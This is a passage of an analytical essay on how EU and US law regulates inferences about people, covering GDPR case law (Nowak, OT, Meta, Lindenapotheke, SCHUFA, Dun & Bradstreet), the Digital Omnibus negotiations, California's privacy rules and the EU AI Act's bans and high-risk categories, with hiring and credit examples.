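where A is the model's accuracy and B is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. A model that is right 85% of the time would have a gain of (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.5, which means that it closes half the distance between blind guessing and perfection. The law would set a minimum gain and list the traits that count.

A provider can train its model to refuse to guess a stranger's religion. The model would then appear to lack this ability when tested, even if it could still guess correctly when someone phrased the request differently. A capability test therefore has to include serious attempts to get around refusals, as tests for dangerous knowledge do.

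The trouble is that nearly every competent language model would pass. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and who is writing affects what comes next. For a trait t, the rules of probability give

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, t) · P(t | text)

where the sum runs over the possible values of t. The last factor, P(t | text), is an inference about the writer. The equation doesn't prove that a model calculates this factor separately, but it shows why training rewards a model for picking up clues about the writer whenever they help with prediction.

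Ordinary reading comprehension also depends on such inferences. Someone who writes that their insulin pump broke on the way to their daughter's school almost certainly has diabetes and is a parent. A model that couldn't infer this would misunderstand the message and give poor advice about the pump. The 18 models that guessed gender and ethnicity from résumés were all highly accurate. Researchers often study how models encode traits by using ones with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far below the EU's upper threshold.

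Such a test would be too easy to separate capable models. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so all models far above that difficulty score close to 100%. A regulator could make the test harder, for example by requiring a model to detect a rare illness from three sentences about something else. This would rank models by skill, but the ranking would do little to predict who gets hurt. A mediocre model with access to a company's e-mail can reveal more about its staff than an excellent one given only a single question about a recipe.

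The test would be more useful for informing the people who deploy models than for deciding which models the law covers. A provider could publish how accurately its model infers each trait and from which kinds of clues. The employer in version (c) would then know, before reading any applications, that the model can infer ethnicity from the languages on a résumé.

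## When does data protection law regulate an inference?

The GDPR applies when a computer processes personal data, whatever the model's size or technique, so it covers the employer's points rule in version (a), the statistical model in version (b) and the agent in version (c). In each case the employer needs a lawful ground for using the résumés and must tell applicants what it does with them. A few specific provisions determine whether the GDPR also regulates what the employer concludes about an applicant. In these provisions the employer is the "controller", meaning the party that decides why and how to process the data.

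| Provision | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | The data reveal a trait such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, or concern health or sexual orientation | The controller may not process the data without an exception, such as explicit consent |
| Article 15 | The controller holds personal data about someone | The person can get a copy and, for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
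| Article 16 | The data are inaccurate | The controller must correct them |
| Article 22 | A decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | The controller needs a contract that makes the decision necessary, a law that authorises it, or explicit consent |

Article 22 mentions profiling, but profiling alone does not trigger it. None of the four provisions uses the word "inference", so their effect on inferences depends largely on how the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) reads them.

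### Is an assessment personal data?

Articles 15 and 16 of the GDPR apply to an inference only if it is personal data. In YS and M and S (2014), the CJEU held that a case officer's legal analysis of a residence permit application was not personal data, although the applicant's details in it were. People who had applied for permits in the Netherlands wanted to see the "minute", an internal document in which the officer records those details and analyses them under immigration law. The Court applied the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive. It reasoned that an applicant can check and correct a date of birth but not a legal argument, and that the directive existed to protect privacy rather than to open up administrative files.

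If the same reasoning applied to hiring, an applicant could see the employment dates the employer holds but not the conclusion the employer drew from them. The CJEU took a broader view in Nowak (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his marked script. The Court ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. Opinions and assessments count as personal data if they relate to a person by their content, purpose or effect. A forecast that an applicant will leave within a year relates to her in all three ways, because it is about her, the employer uses it to evaluate her, and it may lead the employer to reject her.

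The Court did not overrule YS in Nowak. The simplest way to reconcile the two judgments is to confine YS to reasoning about the law and apply Nowak to judgements about a person, though Wachter and Mittelstadt find the case law inconsistent. They also think that people's rights over an inference matter more than whether it counts as personal data, and Nowak offered much less on those rights than on what counts as personal data.

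The right to correct data depends on what the data are for. An exam script records what a candidate knew on the day, so a wrong answer is an accurate record of that, and Nowak could not use data protection law to correct it. The examiner's comments would be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up two scripts or the comments misreported the examiner's view, but not merely because the examiner judged harshly.

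Predictions are even harder to correct. Suppose version (b) gives an applicant a 70% chance of leaving within a year, but another employer hires her and she stays for ten years. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because it allowed a 30% chance that she would stay. A statistician can test such a forecast only across many people, by checking whether about 70 of every 100 applicants with that score leave within a year. Article 16 gives the right to correct data to each person individually, and she doesn't have the other applicants' records.

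Wachter and Mittelstadt read the Court as letting people challenge what goes into an evaluation but not the evaluation itself, so they call inferences "economy class" personal data. Anyone who objects to the result has to use the law of the relevant sector, such as employment law or the rules on exam appeals.

### Data from which someone could infer a trait

Article 9 has developed in the opposite direction. It prohibits processing data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions and certain other traits, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija (2022) concerned whether the prohibition covers data that reveal a trait only indirectly.

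Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and a state ethics commission published most of each declaration online. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but a partner's name can suggest someone's sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" some traits and data "concerning" others, including sexual orientation. The Advocate General, who advises the CJEU before it rules, noted that "revealing" suits indirect evidence while "concerning" seems to require a closer link. The CJEU declined to treat the two groups of traits differently, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data also uses "reveal". It held that Article 9 covers data that can disclose a trait through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

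OT concerned information that anyone on the internet could read, but Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (2023) showed that the ruling was not limited to publication. Germany's competition authority had objected to how Meta collected data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps, linked the data to their accounts and used them. Some of those sites and apps, such as a political party's site or a gay dating app, relate to sensitive traits. The CJEU ruled that Article 9 applies if the data could reveal such a trait, even if the user typed nothing into the site.

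The Court also decided that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is true and whether or not the company was looking for it, because the risk to people's rights is serious either way. A company that wrongly concludes that a user is gay can't use the mistake as a defense. Before this ruling, Wachter and Mittelstadt had discussed whether protection against sensitive inferences depends on intention and reliability, and the law has since moved in the direction they wanted on that point.

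Two further parts of the judgment widen its effect. When a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one block and can't separate them at that stage, a single sensitive item brings the whole block under the prohibition. And the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" is narrow. Visiting a website doesn't make the visit public, and clicking "Like" does so only if the user has clearly chosen to show it to everyone, as the operative part on FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* page sets out. (FRA is the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights.)

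The main limit is that the German court still had to determine whether the data "actually" allowed a sensitive trait to be revealed. This leaves room to argue that reading about a party is different from supporting it. In a passage quoted on JD Supra, the Advocate General doubted that it was relevant, or always possible, to separate people who are interested in a subject from people who belong to the category.

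### How probable must the inference be?

In the next case, the link between the data and the inference was weaker. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only medicines that need no prescription through Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the orders contained health data and that customers hadn't explicitly consented. According to Fratini (2024), the Advocate General advised that such orders were not health data. The Court disagreed in CJEU's *Lindenapotheke* (2024), holding that an order links a person to a medicine and its uses, and that data need only be "capable of revealing" something about health.

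The CJEU's press release on the case, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), explains that "a certain degree of probability" that customers are buying for themselves is enough, even though they might be buying for someone else. The pharmacist must therefore tell customers how he will use their data and obtain their explicit consent.

There are actually two uncertain steps between an order and a conclusion about the customer's health. Say that 60% of orders for a hay fever tablet are for the customer, that 95% of people who take the tablet have hay fever, and that 20% of everyone else does. Then

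P(customer has hay fever | order) = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65

The Court dealt mainly with the first step, whether the tablets are for the customer. The second step was easy because medicines have official uses, but for most other data it is the difficult one. If a shopper's choice of soap raises the probability that she is pregnant from 2% to 4%, the choice carries some information about her health, but it would be odd to say that it reveals a pregnancy. The judgment doesn't specify a minimum probability.

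Where the line falls matters a great deal for the employer, because the languages on a résumé can reveal ethnicity, as Tan and colleagues found. A résumé that mentions Tamil reveals at least as much about ethnic origin as an order for tablets does about health. Read literally, the case law means that an employer holding résumés is already processing special-category data, even in version (a), where the points rule ignores languages.

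On this reading, Article 9 is broader than a rule that applies only when someone draws an inference, because it depends on what someone could infer from the data. This makes enforcement much easier, since a regulator can examine the résumés without having to prove what the employer or its software concluded. Whether the same reasoning covers latent inferences inside a model is a separate question.

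As a result, Article 9 becomes over-inclusive, which is the first fault on Schuett's list. Surnames, addresses, diets and photographs all give some information about sensitive traits. A court could narrow the rule by requiring a strong link between the data and the trait, and the word "actually" in the Meta judgment gives some basis for this. A court would find it much harder to limit the rule to companies that want to know the trait, because the Court has already rejected that condition.

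### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 applies to decisions that organisations make about people. A German bank refused a loan to a person known in court as OQ after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave OQ a low score for the probability of repayment. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its general method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it had made no decision because the bank had refused the loan.

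Article 22 requires a decision, purely automated processing and a significant effect, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains. SCHUFA clearly produced its scores automatically, and a refusal of credit is clearly significant, so the dispute was over whether a score is a decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

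The Court wanted to close a gap. If the bank alone had taken a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its logic, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it had never seen, as TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* points out. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that it therefore protects people even if they don't invoke it.

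This brings Article 22 close to an inference-based trigger, though only for inferences that someone relies on. If a vendor calculates the forecasts in version (b) and the employer nearly always follows them, the vendor has made an automated decision about each applicant, even though it has never rejected anyone. Article 22 doesn't apply to forecasts the employer ignores, and the vendor may not know whether the employer follows them. The ruling also leaves open how much reliance counts as "strongly", because the Court took its description of the banks' practice from the German court that referred the case.

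A high rate of agreement between manager and model is limited evidence that the manager relies on the model, because a manager who reads every file carefully and has good judgement may agree with an accurate forecast 95% of the time without relying on it. A better check would be to hide the score on a random set of files and see whether the manager's decisions change.

SCHUFA and the Article 9 cases also reinforce each other through Article 22(4), which generally bars automated decisions based on special-category data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits them for reasons of substantial public interest. If a postcode or language counts as revealing ethnic origin, many scoring systems may break this rule even if they have no field for ethnicity.

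### What a company has to explain

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The CJEU ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. Handing over an algorithm or a long technical description is not enough. It may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

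For a logistic regression, this kind of explanation is easy to calculate. Suppose version (b) gives an applicant a 60% chance of leaving, the employer rejects everyone above 50%, and each year in the last job lowers the total s by 0.2. A 60% probability corresponds to s = ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405, and 50% to s = 0. The applicant would have needed 0.405 / 0.2, or about two more years in her last job. This is useful to her and discloses very little of the formula. The agent in version (c) has no comparable formula, but the employer could change the résumé and run the agent again.

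Companies often reply that their methods are trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that objects on this ground must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A national law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian provision did in principle.

The judgment improves people's access to explanations but doesn't require the explained inference to be sound. A credit agency could describe clearly and truthfully how it lowers people's scores for moving house often, and Article 15 would not require it to show that frequent movers repay less reliably.

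### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right to fill this gap several years before most of these rulings. It would apply to "high-risk inferences", meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify and are used in important decisions. The main examples of hard-to-verify inferences are predictions and opinions. A decision is important if it has a legal or similarly significant effect, the threshold used in Article 22.

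Before using such inferences, the controller would have to justify

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

Afterwards, people could challenge an inference as unreasonable.

For version (b), the employer would first have to defend the use of employment gaps, which may reflect childcare or illness. It would then have to explain why a forecast of who leaves within a year matters for the job, which would be difficult if the contract lasted six months. Finally, it would have to publish or submit evidence of how often the model is wrong. The forecast might pass this last test, but the judgement that people who leave early lack diligence would not, because, as Mukundan and colleagues showed, the records alone can't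 support it. The right would therefore work best if the employer had to justify each inference separately.

A model's reliability can be measured, but whether data are an "acceptable" basis for an inference is a moral and political judgement. Reasonable people will disagree, for example, about whether an insurer may use data on someone's shopping. Employers would want to know in advance what a regulator will accept. Without a list or a body of decisions, the right would do badly on Schuett's test of precision.

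Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge conflicts with trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. The Austrian ruling has weakened the conflict with trade secrets by providing a way to examine secret methods without publishing them. Freedom of expression is a harder problem, because people draw unreasonable conclusions about one another all the time, and a duty to justify them beforehand would be intolerable for a journalist or a restaurant critic. Limiting the right to important decisions addresses part of this objection, but the definition also covers inferences that only damage a reputation.

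Since they wrote, it has become harder to justify an inference in advance, because doing so requires knowing what the system will infer. The employer knows this in version (b), where the model produces one forecast. In version (c), the agent can produce inferences about health, family plans or temperament that nobody asked for, and these can differ from one résumé to the next.

Court cases since 2022 have addressed some of the complaints behind the proposal. Article 9 no longer depends on accuracy or intention, a score can count as a decision, and companies must give a real explanation. The proposal's core idea, a general duty to show that an inference is sound, is still missing.

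### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission instead proposed to loosen the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. A draft that leaked shortly before would have limited most of Article 9's protection to data that *directly* reveal a trait. This would have reversed OT and most of what followed from it. A partner's name, a visit to a party's website and a list of languages would probably have lost their special protection. The published proposal did not include this restriction.

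The published version still proposed changes to other rules that affect inferences. It would have made the definition of personal data depend more on whether the particular organisation holding the data can identify the person. It also rewrote Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised this change as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the change might have made it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract.

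The early Council compromise text that EDRi assessed deleted both changes. It kept a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data in AI systems but added conditions. Developers would have to try not to collect such data, remove any they find, and protect whatever they can't remove without disproportionate effort. EDRi objects that sensitive data could still remain in AI systems. But if Article 9 covers everything from which someone could deduce a trait, every large collection of human writing contains sensitive data, and lawmakers will have to either permit some of it or effectively ban training on ordinary text.

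The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the present definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names and similar identifiers with codes). The position would also let companies train AI on personal data without consent by relying on their "legitimate interest", but people would have a right to object. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

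noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the AI provision "digital expropriation". The group, which the privacy campaigner Max Schrems leads, reads the text as making almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful, and says the added safeguards only repeat duties that exist already. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, describes an earlier October draft more cautiously, as a permission for companies that meet certain standards. The critics are right that the provision is unusually broad, though a lawful ground under Article 6 would not by itself lift the separate prohibition in Article 9.

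Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia raised a different objection during the negotiations, which was that a special permission for AI would end the GDPR's neutrality about technology. The EU would be adding a technique-based trigger to a law that has worked without one. Banks have argued that logistic regression isn't AI in order to avoid the AI Act's duties. If being AI also made it easier to use personal data, some of the same companies might want logistic regression to count as AI. The Commission's proposal took its definition of an AI system from the AI Act, so the uncertainty about what "infers" means would carry over to the GDPR.

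Supporters of reform are also unhappy. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complains that the Council was removing proposed changes to the law and leaving more of its interpretation to regulators. He blames regulators' "maximalist readings" for the need for reform. His complaint fits Article 9 less well, because the Court gave that article its broadest readings.

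Parliament has yet to agree its position. Its committees on civil liberties and industry published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the joint draft largely preserves the safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break your rights are not*, the joint draft avoided some disputed issues because the political groups disagree.

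The two members in charge disagree as well. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, said at a consumer group's event that she accepts no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Ströbele Romero reports that by October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament expects to have a position in February 2027 and can't begin negotiating the final text with the Council until it does.

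### California regulates inferences by name

Unlike the GDPR's main provisions, the California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly mentions inferences. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws from other information "to create a profile about a consumer" reflecting, for example, the person's preferences, behaviour, intelligence or abilities. The law applies mainly to larger businesses, and since 2023 it has fully covered job applicants as well as customers.

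In March 2022 the state's Attorney General concluded in a published opinion that people can see the inferences a business has generated itself, if the business drew them from the kinds of information listed in the law and used them to create a profile. It doesn't matter whether the business got the underlying facts from the consumer, bought them or found them in public records. An inference can count as personal information even if the public record it was drawn from does not. The business can keep its algorithm secret but generally must disclose the inference, such as "likely voter".

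The condition about a profile excludes trivial cases. A business that works out a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel, and then deletes it, has made an inference but has not created a profile. The exclusion depends on what the business does with the inference, whereas the CJEU's reading of Article 9 depends on what the data could reveal.

The two systems also treat intention differently. Californians can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, such as data on health or ethnic origin, but only if the business collects or processes the information to infer characteristics about them. This right therefore doesn't cover résumés that mention languages if an employer merely stores them. The Californian approach also gives businesses a reason to claim that they never meant to infer anything, a defence that the CJEU rejected in Meta.

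California's right to delete personal data is worded more narrowly than its right to see that data. The right to delete applies to information that a business collected *from* the consumer, so a business can argue that it does not cover the business's own inferences. Someone may learn that a shop has labelled them "in debt" and still be unable to make it delete the label.

California has also had privacy regulations on "automated decisionmaking technology" since January 2026, separate from the employment discrimination rules it adopted in 2025. The privacy regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. When such technology is used for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare, the regulations generally require a notice beforehand, a way to opt out and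 an explanation on request. For existing systems, these duties begin on 1 January 2027.

A technology doesn't substantially replace a human if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This test is more precise than the CJEU's phrase "draws strongly", but an employer can more easily arrange its procedures to satisfy it. The regulations also contain something close to Wachter and Mittelstadt's reliability test. An employer doesn't have to offer applicants an opt-out if it uses the system only to assess their ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Version (b) might not qualify for this exception, because it predicts who will leave rather than who can do the work.

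The same regulations clearly impose a duty based on inference. A business must carry out a risk assessment if it uses automated processing to infer traits such as a job applicant's or employee's health, reliability, performance or behaviour from systematic observation. The duty applies even if no automated decision follows. It would cover software that monitors staff at their computers and estimates who is stressed, but probably not version (b), which reads application forms without observing anyone.

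Colorado has its own category, "sensitive data inferences". In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey gives the example of a company that infers someone's religion from location data showing a visit to a mosque. Without the person's explicit consent, the company must delete the inference within hours. Dickey points out that a company has to know who a person is to notify them or ask for their consent. A home assistant that detects someone's spouse coming in late every night and starts recommending insomnia remedies has inferred something about a person who never signed up and whom it may be unable to name.

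## Which inferences does the EU AI Act regulate?

The AI Act is more selective than the GDPR. It bans a few kinds of inference about people, classifies others as high-risk and does not regulate the rest. A high-risk system is legal, but its provider must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

Article 5 lists the banned practices, which now number nine, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and Article 6 explains how to apply that list. The table shows the clauses that depend most directly on an inference. "Biometric data" means data that a system derives by technical processing from someone's body or behaviour, such as facial images, fingerprints or a way of walking.

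| Data that go in | What the system infers | Purpose or setting | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling or personality traits alone | Risk that a person will commit a crime | Crime prediction | Ban, Article 5(1)(d) |
| Biometric data, on the Commission's reading | Emotions | Work and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Ban, Article 5(1)(f) |
| Biometric data | Race, religion or philosophical belief, political views, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life | Sorting individuals in any setting | Ban, Article 5(1)(g) |
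| Profiling combined with other evidence | Risk of offending or reoffending | Law enforcement | High-risk, Annex III point 6(d) |
| Personal data | Personal aspects, through profiling | Detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime | High-risk, Annex III point 6(e) |
| Biometric data | Emotions | Wherever the ban does not apply | High-risk, Annex III point 1(c) |
| Biometric data | Other sensitive traits, such as health | Sorting individuals | High-risk, Annex III point 1(b) |
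| Personal data | Any personal aspect | Any use listed in Annex III | High-risk with no exemption, Article 6(3) |

The Act's high-risk list covers many of the inferences that its bans do not. For example, a shop may not use a camera to infer whether its cashiers are angry, but using the same system on customers is legal and classed as high-risk.

Annex III also lists uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that involve an inference but depend more on the setting. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), for example, a system that estimates whether a woman will repay a personal loan is high-risk. If she instead backs a loan to her company, the credit-scoring entry does not cover the lender's assessment of her creditworthiness, because the company is the main beneficiary.

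### Predicting crime from a profile

The Act bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime only if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe an exception for systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The police may not use software that scores residents' risk of offending from their age, address and job history alone, but they may use software to help assess a suspect after finding stolen goods in his garage.

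Cases in between are harder. Suppose a program computes

risk = 0.95 × profile + 0.05 × evidence

where both inputs run from 0 to 1. The program doesn't rely solely on profiling, since evidence is one of its inputs, but the evidence can change the result by at most 0.05. If a court only counted inputs, developers could avoid the ban by adding a token fact. A better test would be whether realistic changes in the evidence change what the police do.

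The Commission also excludes predictions about places, companies and administrative offences from the ban. Article 5(1)(d) concerns inferences about individuals, so it allows a forecast of burglaries on a particular street, even if the forecast leads officers to stop the people who live there.

### Sensitive traits from faces and bodies

The ban on inferring sensitive traits from biometric data covers most of the traits in Article 9 of the GDPR, but not health. A system that infers from someone's walk that they have Parkinson's disease is therefore high-risk rather than banned. The ban also says "race" where Article 9 says "racial or ethnic origin", so it is arguable whether the ban covers ethnicity.

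It is unclear whether Annex III covers biometric systems that infer gender or age. It refers to "sensitive or protected" attributes, which could include both, since discrimination law protects them. But the draft guidelines explain which biometric systems are high-risk by referring to the traits in Article 9, which include neither gender nor age.

The Act permits some processing of sensitive traits to prevent discrimination. The ban has an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer could label face images by race to check whether a dataset represents everyone. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a, which also allows providers and deployers to process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough,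 and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

### Emotions from keystrokes and from words

The bans on inferring emotions and sensitive traits regulate technique as well as inference, because they depend on both what a system concludes about a person and the kind of data it analyses.

Under the draft guidelines, a system that infers emotions from the way someone types uses biometric data, as does one that analyses facial expressions or posture. Systems that infer emotions from the content of typed text, or through stylometry (the statistical analysis of writing style), do not use biometric data.

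The AI Act's treatment of stylometry is hard to justify. Unlike the GDPR, the Act counts data as biometric even if they can't identify anyone, so a typing rhythm shared by thousands of people can qualify. But it doesn't count writing style as biometric, even though writing is also behaviour and a distinctive style can reveal an anonymous author.

The example about text is also narrow, because it describes a system that determines the tone of an article rather than one that monitors employees' messages. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work and doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission treats this as a ban on emotion recognition systems, which the Act defines by their use of biometric data, but a court could read the words more broadly.

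Suppose an employee types to a colleague, "I can't face another week of this." One program measures the pauses between her keystrokes and another analyzes the message's text. Both infer that she is distressed and report it to her employer. The Commission interprets the ban as covering only the program that measures pauses. The program that analyzes text would probably still be high-risk if the employer used it to monitor staff, because Annex III covers the management of workers.

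There are good reasons to be stricter about signals from the body. People choose their words but have little control over their typing rhythm or facial expressions, which makes it harder to keep a feeling private. A system with a camera can also analyse people who have written and said nothing.

But much of the harm comes from what the employer does with the result, and that can be the same in both cases. If 50 of a company's 1,000 employees are distressed, a program that correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the others will flag 40 people correctly and 190 wrongly. Only 17% of those it flags are distressed. This arithmetic is the same whether the program measured keystrokes or read messages. A more accurate program would mislabel fewer people, but it could also expose more people who wanted to hide their distress.

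The best argument for leaving text out is that a ban on every inference about emotion would cover too much. It would apply to a writing assistant that warns an employee that her e-mail sounds angry, and few people would want to prohibit that. Lawmakers could avoid this by banning the use of inferred emotions to evaluate staff, whatever data the system analyses. That ban would cover both monitoring programs but still allow the writing assistant.

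The same gap exists for ethnicity. Tan and colleagues found that a model can infer it from the languages on a résumé. Article 5(1)(g) doesn't apply because a résumé is not biometric data, though Article 9 of the GDPR may.

### How profiling removes an exemption

A system with a use listed in Annex III is normally high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that are meant only to

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade;
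- improve the result of something a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasons, including why the system doesn't profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the classification and penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

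A provider can't exempt a system just by requiring a person to review its output. Under California's privacy regulations, by contrast, meaningful human review can take a hiring system outside the rules on automated decisions.

If a listed system profiles people, it is always high-risk. The Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which the draft guidelines divide into three elements:

1. the processing is automated;
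2. it uses personal data;
3. its objective is to evaluate personal aspects of a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company.

All AI systems meet the automation requirement for profiling, so providers need to look at the other two requirements. An evaluation must include some prediction, assessment or judgement. Sorting people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling, but using such facts to predict their behaviour is. A customs system that predicts which goods will break import rules doesn't profile anyone if it assesses only the consignments, even though it uses information about the businesses that ship them.

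Version (b), the employer's forecast of who will leave, meets all three elements because it uses applicants' records to predict their behaviour. If it counts as an AI system, which is uncertain for logistic regression, it is high-risk and cannot be exempted from that category.

An employer might use a tool that copies facts from résumés into a table. Filling in a column for years of experience requires no judgement about the applicant, so the tool may qualify for the Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks. If the provider adds a column that rates each applicant's reliability, the tool profiles people and loses the exemption.

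### A tool that checks recruiters

The Commission's hiring example concerns the recruiters rather than the applicants. A company uses a tool to find recruitment decisions that depart from its past practice, so it can correct inconsistencies before it finishes hiring. The tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

An AI tool that detects when recruiters depart from their past decisions could qualify for an exemption from the EU AI Act's high-risk classification. But a tool that evaluates the recruiters is profiling them, so it is high-risk even if it never assesses an applicant.

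The distinction is narrow. Suppose two recruiters each interview 50 similar applicants, and the company has usually advanced half of such applicants. One recruiter advances 25 and the other only 10. A tool that flags 15 of the second recruiter's rejections for another look might be exempt, but one that reports "this recruiter is unusually harsh" would not be. Yet if the flagged files carry the recruiters' names, a manager can reach the same conclusion by counting them.

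In the draft guidelines, the answer in a similar public-sector case depends on purpose. A tool that checks officials' past eligibility decisions does not profile the officials if the provider intends it for quality control and it does not evaluate their performance. The words "to evaluate" in the GDPR's definition of profiling give some support to this focus on purpose.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider has to consider what it intends its system to evaluate, not everything that someone could work out from the results. This makes the profiling rule narrower than Article 9 of the GDPR, which can apply even if a company never wanted to learn the sensitive trait. Providers can apply the intent test before they sell a product, but it gives them a reason to describe the product's purpose narrowly.

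The profiling rule may matter less than it seems for the people a system is supposed to assess. The Commission reads the exemptions narrowly and does not apply them to systems that rank people or recommend an outcome in a particular case. A tool that rates applicants would usually not qualify for an exemption even without the profiling rule. The rule matters more when a tool's main task could be exempt but the tool also evaluates someone else, as in the recruiter example.

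These interpretations come from draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, only the draft was available. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, though Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, expects national authorities to follow them.

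### The profiling paradox

Nannini (2025) argues in *From Categorical to Contextual* that the rule treats helpful personalisation like harmful profiling. He calls this the "profiling paradox" and applies it mainly to recommender systems, which choose or rank what users see.

His objection starts with the AI Act's use of the GDPR's definition of profiling. In the GDPR, the broad definition helps to ensure that people have rights over automated evaluations of them. The AI Act uses it to help decide how risky a system is. A music service that studies what someone listens to and a credit scorer that studies how someone pays bills both evaluate personal aspects, but only the credit scorer's evaluation can lead to someone being refused a loan.

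Nannini says the rule confuses processing data with influencing behaviour and prevents regulators from treating each kind of profiling in proportion to its risk. He also thinks it rewards companies for choosing opaque systems that don't profile people over transparent ones that do.

To remedy this, he proposes that courts interpret "significant risk" in Article 6(3) through a test of "graduated influence". They would consider how much weight the system has in a decision, whether people can reverse the outcome, how transparent the system is and how much control users have.

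Nannini contrasts the rule with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform's duties increase with its size and reach. All online platforms that use recommender systems must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer a version that does not use profiling.

The draft guidelines provide a good reply to the music example, because recommending music isn't among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The Commission says that the high-risk category covers only those specific uses and that the list is exhaustive, whereas Nannini describes it as covering systems in any of the "areas" the uses are grouped under. Profiling rules out an exemption for a listed system, but it doesn't make an unlisted one high-risk.

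Nannini's argument is stronger for helpful systems whose use is listed in Annex III. Suppose a maths app estimates what each pupil has learned and selects the next exercise. Evaluating learning outcomes is a listed use, and the estimate is profiling, so the app is high-risk. Under his test, it might not be, because each choice matters little, the next lesson can correct a mistake and the teacher can override it. It would still be high-risk if a school used the same estimate to place pupils in a lower stream for a year.

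The incentive he describes is plausible here too. A provider might avoid the high-risk rules by giving every pupil the same exercises, even if some of them learn less as a result.

But his remedy is hard to reconcile with the text, which says that a listed system is "always" high-risk if it profiles people. The Commission also thinks the text doesn't allow a separate assessment of risk beyond the four exemptions. When the EU amended other parts of Article 6 in 2026, it left paragraph 3 unchanged.

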